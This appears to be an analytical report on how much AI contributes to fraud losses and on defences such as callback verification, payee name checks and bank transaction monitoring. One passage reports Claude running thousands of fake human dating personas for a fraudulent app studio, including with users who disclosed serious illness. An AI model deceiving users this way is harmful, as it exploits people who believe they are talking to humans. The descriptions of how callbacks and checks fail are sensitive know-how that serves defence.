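The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small gangs take $0.5 million each, 100 large ones take $4.5 million each, and AI tools don't increase what any gang takes. Large gangs have more money and staff to equip, so 90 of them buy the tools, but only 10 small gangs do.

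| | Small gangs | Large gangs | Average taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 10 | 90 | $4.1 million |
| Did not | 90 | 10 | $0.9 million |

The buyers take about 4.5 times as much, even though the tools are useless. Some or most of the real gap could likewise be unrelated to the tools. A few very large operations could also raise the average.

Operations linked to AI sellers received 35.1 payments a day, about nine times the 3.89 received by other operations, according to Chainalysis figures reported in The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Because they took in only 4.5 times as much money, their payments must have been about half as large, or the operations must have lasted about half as long, or some mixture of the two. The Next Web concludes that the gangs reached more people and persuaded more of them. The figures are consistent with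 wider reach, but they don't include how many people refused, so they can't show that the gangs became more persuasive. They are equally consistent with large gangs that always had more victims.

The comparison could also understate any benefit from AI. Chainalysis would count a gang that uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, among those without AI, because neither leaves a trace on the ledger. A Kenyan survivor of KK Park said in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) that many of the forced workers around him used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans.

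A better test would follow the same gangs before and after their first purchase and compare them with gangs of similar size that bought nothing. Chainalysis has the kind of data needed for this. It also sells tracing services to institutions worried about fraud, so it could benefit from an alarming number.

### More output per worker, or fewer workers?

The compounds don't appear to be cutting staff. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July was using ChatGPT to write job adverts for "chatters", with flights, meals and visas included. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in October 2025, though some replaced demolished sites, and devices from KK Park turned up at one of the new compounds. In Africa, 72 per cent of the countries that INTERPOL surveyed reported scam centres. Gangs also have little reason to buy software that monitors workers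 unless they expect to keep them.

The strongest evidence of replacement comes from a business outside the compounds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and promised that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 false personas, all run by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 people. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more messages.

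The personas produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person sending one message every 20 seconds for twelve hours would send 2,160, so matching that daily volume would take about 80 people. The studio also hired people through gig work, about one for every three AI personas, to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls. A smaller model offered these workers three replies to choose from.

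If a user never asked for a call, the whole deception could run without staff. Each payment was presumably small, and the apps collected it automatically, so nobody had to talk the user through a bank transfer. Full automation has therefore arrived first in a fraud that takes a little money from many people, where human labour would have wiped out the profit. The studio also had to pay its workers, whereas compounds force theirs to work. This difference supports what insiders told Gressel's team about why gangs had not automated whole conversations.

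Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app and did not reveal the lie about human users. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model given one piece of a fraud cannot distinguish that piece from honest work.

In the large investment scams that investigators have documented, people still handle the stage when victims send large sums. Ari Redbord of the tracing firm TRM Labs told the Associated Press that the industry may be heading for a time when "you don't need human scammers anymore", and INTERPOL warns of AI agents that can plan and carry out a complete fraud campaign. Full automation is a reasonable forecast given how well current models handle long tasks.

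### What has reached a court

Raids on fraud groups mostly turn up phones, written scripts and frightened people. When Philippine police raided a complex in March 2024, the workers had been following a script to pose as a senior employee of China's state oil company, according to the Associated Press (2025). American prosecutors who charged the Cambodian businessman Chen Zhi in October 2025 described rooms holding 1,250 phones that controlled some 76,000 social media accounts. Both operations worked at great scale with methods that need no language model. But investigators could easily miss a chatbot during a raid, because it is only a page in a browser.

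Convictions of compound managers that rest on proof of AI use are hard to find. Britain and the United States prosecute AI-enabled fraud under existing fraud and cybercrime laws, as Di Girolamo notes, so prosecutors there seldom need to prove that AI was used. The use of AI may still become an issue in court in the New York case against three men accused of imitating executives, because prosecutors allege that the men used AI to do it.

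## How much of the money lost to fraud involves AI?

Courts and the bodies that count fraud losses have seldom recorded whether criminals used AI. In its figures for 2025, however, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from the public, began labelling complaints that mention AI.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints involving AI therefore make up about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of the losses.

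Investment fraud makes up $632 million, or 71 per cent, of the AI total, compared with 41 per cent of all losses. The table shows how much of each crime's losses came from complaints that mention AI.

| Type of crime | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| BEC | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
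| Romance scams and false relatives | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Impersonating government | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363m | $13m | 3.5% |

Cloned voices and faked faces are most useful for impersonation, but victims of BEC and government impersonation mention AI least. The $30 million figure for BEC is almost certainly too low for a whole year, even allowing for victims who are outside the United States or don't report to the FBI. Fideuram alone sent criminals about three times as much, and the three men charged in New York allegedly took more than four times as much over about two years from companies in the United States and abroad.

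Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, is much more common among the AI complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. For everything else, the averages are $14,500 and $13,100. These smaller gaps could mean that AI helps criminals take a little more, or that big gangs are more likely to use it. They could also arise because people who lose more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

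These comparisons are approximate, because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in losses. Victims' ages do little to distinguish AI-related losses from losses overall, since people aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of the former and 37 per cent of the latter.

### What a mention of AI proves

The FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related. This misses AI use that the victim didn't notice, such as scam compounds' translation software.

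The label can also lead to overcounting. A victim may guess that a smooth caller was a machine. AI may have played only a minor part, such as tidying up a profile photograph. AI can also be the bait, as when a fraudster offers shares in an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist. The US futures regulator warned the public about such offers in January 2024. A victim of this scam would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if a person wrote every word of the pitch. Because this is a form of investment fraud, it may explain part of the high share there.

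The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if AI had played no part in the remaining losses.

Two hypothetical cases show how little we can learn from the number of complaints that mention AI. Each has 1,000 complaints, of which about 22 mention AI, the same share as in the FBI's data.

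| | AI is rare | AI is common |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds in which AI did part of the deceiving | 10 | 500 |
| Victims of those frauds who mention AI | 10 | 20 |
| Other victims who mention AI | 12 | 2 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22 | 22 |

The second case is probably closer to the truth, at least for frauds that depend on long conversations, because gangs already use LLMs to translate and polish messages. But a fraud can involve AI without succeeding because of it. If a gang replaces a bilingual worker with a chatbot, its frauds become AI-enabled, but it may not steal any more money.

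### British losses by type of fraud

British banks don't count AI cases, but they sort APP fraud by the type of deception, which allows an indirect test. If AI impersonation were driving losses, we would expect malicious redirection to rise, since its victims are paying someone they think they know. The table shows totals from UK Finance's categories, in millions of pounds.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
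|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | 284.2 | 240.5 | 198.1 | 160.1 | 139.3 |
| – of which CEO fraud | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| – of which police and bank impersonation | 137.3 | 109.8 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Malicious payee | 298.8 | 244.6 | 261.5 | 323.9 | 437.2 |
| – of which investment scams | 171.7 | 114.1 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
| All APP fraud | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

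APP losses rose 19 per cent in 2025 but stayed just below their 2021 level. Redirection losses halved between 2021 and 2025, while voice cloning became cheap and good. Losses to people posing as the police or a bank fell every year.

UK Finance says the fall in police and bank impersonation probably came from advertising campaigns and from warnings shown to customers as they make a payment. Banks also now check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account. A criminal posing as a bank employee has little use for voice cloning, because the victim has never heard the real employee's voice. The fall counts against the idea that AI impersonation has already overwhelmed British defences, but it doesn't show that cloned voices are harmless, since losses might have fallen further without them.

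CEO fraud is a better test, because the victim often knows the person being copied, but the numbers are small. UK Finance recorded 197 cases in 2025, with an average loss of about £28,000. A single fraud the size of Fideuram's would have made the total roughly fifteen times larger. The data also leave out payments authorised abroad, such as the transfers that Arup's employee made in Hong Kong. UK Finance calls the 2025 total a record low in its foreword, but its table shows a lower total of £4.8 million in 2020.

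Malicious payee losses rose 35 per cent in 2025, and all four types reached their highest recorded level. Losses to investment scams, the largest type, rose 40 per cent, with 26 per cent more cases and an average loss about 11 per cent higher, at £14,900. The average was £14,200 in 2021, so the main change since then is that more people are falling for these scams. AI could produce this pattern by making it easier to hold conversations with victims, but so could more advertising, and UK Finance blames fraudulent adverts and social media posts that promise high returns. It links the 65 per cent rise in advance-fee losses to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that do not exist. AI can write such listings, but they were already easy to write by hand.

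### Delays and gaps in the British figures

UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Part of the 2025 rise therefore comes from scams that began earlier, perhaps in 2023 or 2024, when AI tools were weaker. Likewise, much of the money lost to scams that began in 2025 is not yet in the figures. The figures include only frauds that customers reported to the member firms and in which someone lost money, so they exclude failed attempts, such as a call in which a cloned voice persuaded no one.

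Data on where frauds begin are another possible clue, because cloned voices usually reach victims by phone. In a subset of APP cases, frauds that began through telecommunications fell from 45 per cent of losses in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025. But the share of losses whose origin banks could not establish rose from 4 to 24 per cent. If all the losses of unknown origin had come from frauds that began through telecommunications, that category's share would have risen slightly, from 49 to 52 per cent. The apparent fall could therefore be due to poorer records.

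Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which has the newest figures, reports that APP losses were £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on the same months of 2025. That increase implies losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million for the second half. So APP losses jumped in late 2025 and then stayed level. Investment scams were again the most expensive type, at £126.3 million, and advance-fee losses rose 73 per cent to £34 million. APP cases rose 25 per cent, slightly more than APP losses. Telecommunications accounted for 33 per cent of losses, more than in 2025 as a whole. The article's figures exclude impersonation and CEO fraud, so they don't show whether redirection has kept falling.

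### How a total becomes "AI-driven"

Fraud totals include thefts that don't require AI, though journalists and campaigners often attribute the whole rise to it. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in Britain in 2025. More than half of that, £703 million, was unauthorised fraud, including £110 million from lost and stolen cards, which thieves often get by distracting people at cash machines. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) tags its story as being about AI-driven payment fraud, and its headline puts the £1.28 billion total next to a warning about AI.

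The consumer group Which? (2026) makes a narrower claim, that the rise in APP fraud, especially in transfers within the same bank and abroad, shows the growing sophistication of AI-driven scams. Losses on these two kinds of payment did grow quickly, but they account for only about £22 million of the £92 million increase. Which? notes that the mandatory reimbursement scheme doesn't cover them. Criminals might therefore be steering victims towards payments that banks watch less closely, which would explain the growth even without AI.

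Companies that sell fraud detection make similar claims. In the press release accompanying UK Finance's (2026) figures, Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin says criminals are using advances like AI to drive a surge in authorised fraud, but gives no figure for AI's share. Firms that took part in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments that customers start through third-party apps, described fraud as growing more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally. Their accounts are also anecdotal, though they come from people who handle the cases.

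### Countries where losses fell

Fraud losses have fallen in some countries even though criminals in any country can get the same AI tools, which suggests that AI is not the main influence on losses. Australians' reported scam losses fell by about a third, from about A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, a period in which the government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre to share information between banks, phone companies and platforms. In Singapore, losses fell by about an eighth in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, compared with the same months of 2024. They had risen sharply in 2024, to about S$1.1 billion, but a single victim lost S$125 million of that in cryptocurrency, and one such case can change a small country's trend.

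Consumers in the United States reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023. The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. More persuasive scams could explain the rise, but so could people no longer reporting scams they had seen through. The commission's data include reports passed on by the FBI, so we can't add its total to the FBI's.

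Hong Kong's government has published a rarer figure, an official count of deepfake frauds. In mid-2024 it told legislators that police had recorded three such cases since the start of 2023. Police recorded nearly 40,000 deception cases of all kinds in 2023 alone. The Arup fraud was presumably one of the three, and the HK$200 million lost in it equals about 2 per cent of what fraudsters take in Hong Kong in a typical year. Deepfakes can therefore make up a tiny share of cases and still add noticeably to total losses. But Hong Kong's count has the same weakness as the FBI's, because police can record a deepfake only when somebody notices it.

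### What a counterfactual would need

AI's contribution to fraud losses is how much less criminals would have taken if none of them had AI. Economists call this imagined world a counterfactual. If every gang used AI and it increased their takings by a tenth, AI would be involved in all losses but responsible for only about 9 per cent of them, because a gang that takes £110 with AI would have taken £100 without it.

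To estimate this, researchers would need someone other than the victim to record AI use, such as police examining the phones and computers in a random sample of cases. They would also need data on failed attempts and a comparison group of similar gangs that don't use AI. Chainalysis's comparison lacked both.

Differences in language could provide a natural experiment for estimating how much AI adds to fraud losses. Before LLMs, many foreign scammers could write English, but they found it hard to write convincingly in languages such as Icelandic or Finnish. In an invented example, losses per thousand adults were £10 in both an English-speaking country and a Finnish-speaking one before LLMs, and a few years later they are £16 in the first and £22 in the second. If other changes, such as faster payments, affected both countries equally, the extra £6 estimates what fluent AI writing added in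 the Finnish-speaking country. This estimate would leave out AI's effects on English-language scams, and it would be wrong if the two countries' banks had changed their defences at different speeds.

Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that independent evaluators credited the UK Payment Systems Regulator's policies with reducing fraud losses in their first year, from October 2024. UK Finance's count of APP losses grew during much of that period. Both can be right, because the reimbursement rules cover only certain domestic payments, and a policy can keep losses below what they would otherwise have been while the total still rises. Similarly, AI could be adding to Australian losses even as the total falls.

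Without such a study, the best available evidence is the timing. FBI-recorded losses grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Growth since then has been between 21 and 33 per cent a year. Something other than generative AI drove the earlier growth, and it may still be increasing losses. Cryptocurrency is one candidate, since complaints involving it accounted for 54 per cent of all losses in 2025. They also accounted for 74 per cent of the AI-related losses, so the two explanations overlap.

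### Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion

In the most widely quoted forecast, published in May 2024, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte said generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The FBI recorded $12.5 billion for 2023, close to Deloitte's starting figure, so the FBI's later totals are a fair way to check the forecast.

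The forecast rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027 requires growth of about 34 per cent a year, which would put losses at about $22 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion that year. Losses would now have to grow by about 38 per cent in both 2026 and 2027 to reach the forecast, which is possible but faster than in any year since 2022.

Even if losses reached $40 billion, that wouldn't show that Deloitte was right about AI. Between 2020 and 2023, the FBI's total grew by an average of 44 per cent a year. Extending that trend to 2027, with no assumptions about AI, gives more than $50 billion.

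People often repeat the $40 billion forecast as if it covered only losses to AI-enabled fraud. If it did, the FBI's recorded figure of $893 million would have to grow about 45-fold in two years to reach it. Undercounting could explain some of that gap, but nobody knows how much.

Deloitte also made a more specific forecast that is easier to test. It estimated that if criminals adopt AI aggressively, losses from email fraud that uses generative AI would reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. It started from the $2.7 billion that the FBI recorded for all business email compromise (BEC) in 2022. In 2025 the FBI recorded $3.05 billion for BEC, with or without AI, which is about 13% more. BEC losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach the forecast, even if every case used AI. LLMs are very good at writing the messages that BEC relies on, so if making messages easier to write were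 enough to multiply losses, we would expect to see it in these figures.

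## Does calling back on a known number still stop impersonation?

American losses to business email compromise (BEC) may have grown slowly partly because many companies use callback verification, phoning the supposed sender before acting on a payment email. This advice predates cheap voice cloning. *You can deploy 19th century technology against 21st century scourge* (2021), by an Atlanta Fed staff member, recommends the phone call because the delay gives someone time to double-check. The FBI's public warning *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises confirming any change of account details through a second channel.

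### From a changed account to a phone call

Suppose a supplier emails a company to say it has changed banks and asks for its next payment of £40,000 to go to the new account. A careful accounts department does the following:

1. The clerk stops. Nobody edits the supplier's record or pays the invoice yet, however urgent the email sounds.
2. The clerk finds a phone number for the supplier in a record that existed before the email arrived, such as the signed contract.
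3. The clerk rings that number and asks for the person who normally handles the account.
4. That person reads out the new account number and the amount due, and the clerk compares them with the email.
5. A second employee looks at the clerk's note of the call, including where the phone number came from, and approves the change.

The fourth step matters because criminals often alter genuine messages. AFP (2026), the American association for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 treasury employees in January and found that 39 per cent of organisations still receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted. If the clerk asks only "Did you send us an invoice?", the supplier will truthfully say yes, even if a criminal has altered it.

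An urgent request from an executive needs the same steps. The clerk calls the executive on the number in the staff directory and asks for the payment's purpose, recipient and amount. The company's rules decide who gives the second approval, so the supposed executive can't choose the approver.

### What a perfect clone cannot reach

Calling back works only if the real person, not the criminal, controls the known number. When a criminal calls, the employee has only a voice and a number on a screen to go by. When the employee calls back, the phone network connects them to whoever holds the known number. Even a perfect copy of the finance director's voice doesn't help a criminal who can't receive that call.

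Callback verification doesn't require the clerk to recognise the voice that answers. It works just as well when the clerk has never spoken to the supplier's employee, so it passes the control test even though people are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones.

AI could still strain this check, because better fake requests mean more calls. But the calls cost little compared with the losses from invoice scams. British businesses lost £28 million in 1,217 of these scams in 2025, according to UK Finance, or about £23,000 per scam. A company that handles 100 changes of account a year and spends ten minutes checking each one uses about 17 hours of staff time. If fake requests doubled the number of checks, the company would need about two more working days a year.

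### How often firms really call back

The AFP survey is the best recent evidence on how widely companies use the check. The table shows how many organisations use each control against BEC and how many of those rate it "very effective".

| Control | Have it | Rate it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing an authorised contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| A policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
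| A ban on starting payments from emails | 91% | 53% |
| Senior management's approval above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| A passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Treasury staff rate the callback highest, but this is their opinion, and nobody measured how much money each control saved. The 94 per cent counts organisations that have the rule, whether or not staff follow it for every payment. In 2025, 74 per cent of organisations experienced BEC, counting failed attempts.

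Respondents described two incidents in which a rule existed but failed. In one, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". The scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and somebody entered it before the treasury team could confirm it. The approvers had presumably confirmed that the paperwork was complete.

In the other, an accounts department did call to confirm new bank details, but it used the phone number in the scammer's email. Staff could sincerely have said that they verified changes by phone. Luck saved the company twice. Its system failed to record the new account, so the first payment went to the real client, and when the scammer demanded another payment, the fraudulent account couldn't accept a wire transfer.

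A company could test its accounts staff by sending them realistic requests to change a supplier's details and counting how many call the number on file. Employers already run similar exercises with phishing emails, and the result would be more useful than a survey answer.

### Six ways to lose the independent channel

Calling back fails most simply when the victim takes the number from the attacker, as that accounts department did. The Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney's Office and FBI Phoenix Highlight Email Scams and Preventive Measures* describes scammers who copy everything the victim expects to see in a contact's messages, including the phone number. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* tells customers never to verify a request with contact details from the message itself. British bank customers can follow this rule more easily by hanging up and dialing 159,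 a short number that connects them to their bank.

Some people rely on a video call to verify a request, as Arup's employee did. Sumit Advani, a former treasurer, describes a more careful version in AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026). After somebody used a deepfake to request a wire transfer over Slack, his company required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The recording is useful evidence if something goes wrong, but nobody at the company knows what a new supplier's staff look like, so a criminal could pass with any face, real or generated. If the company arranges the call through a contact it already had, the protection comes from that contact, not the video.

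Secrecy and rank discourage people from calling at all. The impostors at FACC, Maire Tecnimont and Fideuram all said that the deal was confidential, which made checking feel like a breach of trust. But calling the executive who supposedly made the request reveals nothing, because that executive would already know about the deal. Rank is probably harder to overcome, since a junior employee has to risk annoying someone powerful to rule out a fraud they have never experienced.

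Dual approval, in which two people must agree to a payment, gives little protection when the criminals supply the evidence both people see, as they did at Fideuram. Suppose each approver misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fraud in a hundred, but if the second approver looks at the same forged papers as the first, or trusts the first's judgement, both will miss nearly one in ten.

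A callback can also fail because the person who answers believes the lie. If Fideuram's finance head had rung the chairman, Paolo Molesini, on a number he had used for years, he would have reached the real Molesini, who had been deceived himself and would have confirmed the transfers. The finance head needed to ring Carlo Messina, the chief executive the fraudsters were impersonating. A callback therefore has to go to the person in whose name the request was first made, not to the colleague who passed it on.

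Only the last failure breaks the assumption that a known number reaches its owner, because the criminal takes over the real line. In an advisory on the hacking group Scattered Spider, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes criminals who persuaded mobile companies to move a target's number to a SIM card the criminals controlled. Anyone who rang that number would have reached them. In the AFP survey, 36 per cent of organisations that reported fraud on mobile devices had received texts from a known number on a compromised phone.

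Criminals have also done this without AI on ordinary landlines. In Britain in the early 2010s, fraudsters posing as bank staff told people to hang up and ring their bank, but stayed on the line themselves. The call did not end until the fraudsters also hung up, so victims dialled the right number and reached the same gang. Phone companies have since shortened how long a line stays open.

A company can guard against a captured line by ringing a switchboard instead of a mobile, or by ringing two people when the sum is large. It also has to treat a change of phone number as seriously as a change of bank account. Otherwise a criminal can send a new phone number in March and a new account number in April, and the company will call the criminal to confirm the new account.

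### Help desks that reset passwords for strangers

In the spring of 2025, criminals used the same weaknesses against British retailers to get access to computer systems instead of a payment. They went through IT help desks, which let employees back into their accounts when they lose a password.

In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rob Elsey, who runs technology at the Co-op, told MPs that attackers had impersonated a colleague and answered several security questions correctly. The help desk reset the colleague's account, and the attackers began to misuse it about an hour later. They copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and the Co-op took about two weeks to restore its systems.

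Marks & Spencer suffered more. It estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit, before insurance and other savings. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", partly through a third party, and that they had posed as a particular person, using that person's details. An attacker needs to deceive only one of the roughly 50,000 people who work on the company's systems.

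Neither man mentioned a cloned voice when explaining how the criminals got in. A cloned voice would have added little, because staff at a help desk that serves tens of thousands of people don't know their callers' voices.

A caller may not even need to answer identity checks correctly. The American bleach maker Clorox sued its contractor Cognizant over a 2023 hack. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), transcripts in the lawsuit allegedly show support staff handing over passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it performed reasonably.

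The Australian advisory adds that such callers also ask the help desk to move an employee's login codes to a new device. One member of staff can undo the protection those codes provide in a single call. After the attacks on retailers, *Incidents impacting retailers*, by Ellison and Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to review how help desks verify callers' identities before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with wide access.

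A help desk can check a caller's identity by hanging up and ringing the employee on the number in the personnel file. But many people contact a help desk because they have lost their phone. The desk then needs another independent route, such as ringing the employee's manager on a known number or asking the employee to come to an office with identification. That takes time, and a help desk with a queue of callers is under pressure to make exceptions.

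### Agreed words

A code word can help when a callback isn't possible. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identities. If a supposed grandson rings from a police station and his own phone goes unanswered, his grandmother can ask for the word. She has to be the one who asks, since a caller might get it out of her by pretending to check who she is.

An agreed word resembles the security questions that failed at the Co-op, but an impostor can't look it up if the family has never written it down. A date of birth or a manager's name can leak or be found by searching, which software now does with little effort. The Ferrari executive had not agreed a word in advance, but the book recommendation served the same purpose because it came from a recent private conversation.

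Companies use passcodes less than any other control in the table above, perhaps because both firms have to remember and protect them. A passcode also stops being useful once somebody puts it in an email, which the AFP wording rules out. A callback is simpler for a company that already holds its suppliers' numbers.

### Does the name match the account?

Banks can check whether a payee's name matches the account without relying on the customer's judgement of a message. Britain calls this Confirmation of Payee and the EU calls it verification of payee. The Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains the European version. When a customer enters a payment, the customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name belongs to the account. The result is a match, a close match, no match, or verification not possible. For a close match,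 the customer also sees the name the payee's bank holds.

This check is useful against the house-deposit fraud, in which the buyer types the solicitor's name next to a criminal's account number. A language model can't change the name that another bank holds for that account. Britain introduced the check several years before the EU made it compulsory. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that more than 320 organisations offer it, that it covers over 99 per cent of payments on the main instant-transfer system, and that customers use it more than 2 million times a day. The regulator's *Fraud victims get £243 million back* reports that Bank of Ireland UK was fined in February 2026 for introducing the check late.

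British invoice scams have fallen over the same period, from 4,721 cases in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025. Cases on personal accounts fell by more than 60 per cent, but those on business accounts fell by only a third. Payee checks could explain some of this, since a person making a single payment by hand is likely to notice a warning. Public campaigns and criminals' move to fake investments and sales may also have contributed, and the figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

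Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* describes a bank in the Netherlands where domestic invoice fraud dropped significantly after it introduced the check, while fraudulent payments moved abroad. British data loosely fit that pattern. APP losses on international payments, which Confirmation of Payee doesn't cover, rose from £22.7 million in 2020 to £69.6 million in 2025, although UK Finance doesn't say how much of that was redirection.

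The European check is newer, and its early results include many false alarms. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette, two managers at the French bank Natixis, reports that in December and January 66 per cent of checks returned a match, 13 per cent a near match and 19 per cent no match, while the remaining 2 per cent returned no answer. Many mismatches arise because a firm's invoices carry its trading name while its bank holds its legal name.

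Suppose 100 of every million transfers are redirections and the check flags all of them. It would also flag nearly 190,000 honest payments, so about one warning in 1,900 would be correct. People who see that many false alarms will learn to click past them. Cazenave and Hollette report that the check had little effect on the number of transfers, which may mean that many customers saw a mismatch and paid anyway. They recommend matching on company registration or tax numbers, which would avoid much of the confusion over names.

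Most companies also pay suppliers in bulk by sending their bank a file of payments, and most of Natixis's corporate clients had not yet added the check to that process. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, an anti-fraud coordinator who contributed to the Natixis article, says some criminals already explain the warning away by telling the victim that the check works better for individuals, and ask for a transfer in the name of the company's finance chief. She warns that the check could create "a false sense of security".

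Checking payees' names against their account numbers would probably not have stopped the Fideuram fraud, even if the check had covered every bank involved. The criminals supplied the receiving companies' names along with their account numbers, so the two would presumably have matched.

### Rules that have to change, and some that don't

Companies need to require callbacks for payment instructions from everyone, however senior. A chief executive can make this easier by telling staff in advance that they may check any payment instruction, and by taking their calls politely. Senior approval can't replace a callback either, because criminals deliberately impersonate or deceive senior people.

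A voice or a face should no longer be enough to approve a payment, whoever started the call. The FBI says criminals use cloned voices to authorise fraudulent transfers by phone, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A manager may still approve a payment by phone if the employee called a number on file. AFP sums up the change as "procedure, not perception". It also lists a recorded video session among the methods that are harder to fake, which overstates its security unless the company controls who joins.

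AFP also recommends a standard turnaround time for payments, so that a demand for immediate payment stands out. At Fideuram, a two-day hold on all payments to new payees would have given staff time to call Messina before any money left.

Companies can keep using phone calls for these checks. They don't need software that detects synthetic voices to call a supplier on the number in its contract, and a small firm can adopt the whole procedure without buying anything. It needs an accurate list of phone numbers and staff who know they won't get into trouble for using it.

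None of this protects the victim of a malicious payee. An investor who calls the number on file for a false broker reaches the false broker, and the name on the account is the one the investor expects. The Banque de France (2025) predicted that payee checks would reduce fraud that substitutes account details. A year later, its *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) said that overall payment fraud was under control, but called for action against fraud by manipulation, in which the criminal talks the customer into making or approving the payment.

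## Can transaction monitoring catch a payment the customer wants to make?

When callbacks and name checks don't help, as with a fake broker or a fake romantic partner, the victim's bank may be the only other party that can stop the payment. Banks use transaction monitoring software to score payments for signs of fraud, and they delay, question or block some of them. This works well against a thief who has broken into someone's account, but a payment made by a deceived customer is harder to catch.

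### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer presses "send", the software compares the payment with what the bank already knows. It uses the amount, the time, the payee's details, the customer's past payments and the phone or computer in use. Some banks also record behaviour during the session, such as long pauses or unusual typing. If the receiving account is at the same bank, or if banks share information, the software can also use that account's age and recent activity.

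Each clue is weak evidence of fraud on its own. A simple way to combine them is to work out, for each clue, how many times more common it is among frauds than among honest payments, and multiply the odds of fraud by that ratio. The table shows an example with invented figures.

| Clue | Honest payments with it | Frauds with it | Ratio | Chance of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 in 10,000 |
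| The payee is new | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| The payment takes over half the balance | 2% | 40% | 20 | 1 in 57 |
| The receiving account is new and many strangers pay into it | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 78% |

Real systems learn their weights from past cases and allow for clues that overlap, which this multiplication ignores.

The bank then chooses what to do at each level of risk. Most payments go through at once. A higher score may trigger a warning or a question about the payment's purpose. At the highest scores, the bank refuses the payment or holds it until staff have spoken to the customer. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of 60 cases at six firms, describes a victim who tried to make five payments to the same new payee in one day. The sums were fairly low, but the suspicious pattern led the system to hold the last two for manual review,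 and the firm prevented further losses.

These clues don't depend on how the criminal persuaded the customer. The software has no access to the phone call or the video, so the payment data are the same whether the voice clone was perfect or bad. Monitoring therefore passes the control test as far as fakes are concerned. By one account, a Portuguese bank noticed the Fideuram fraud through this kind of monitoring.

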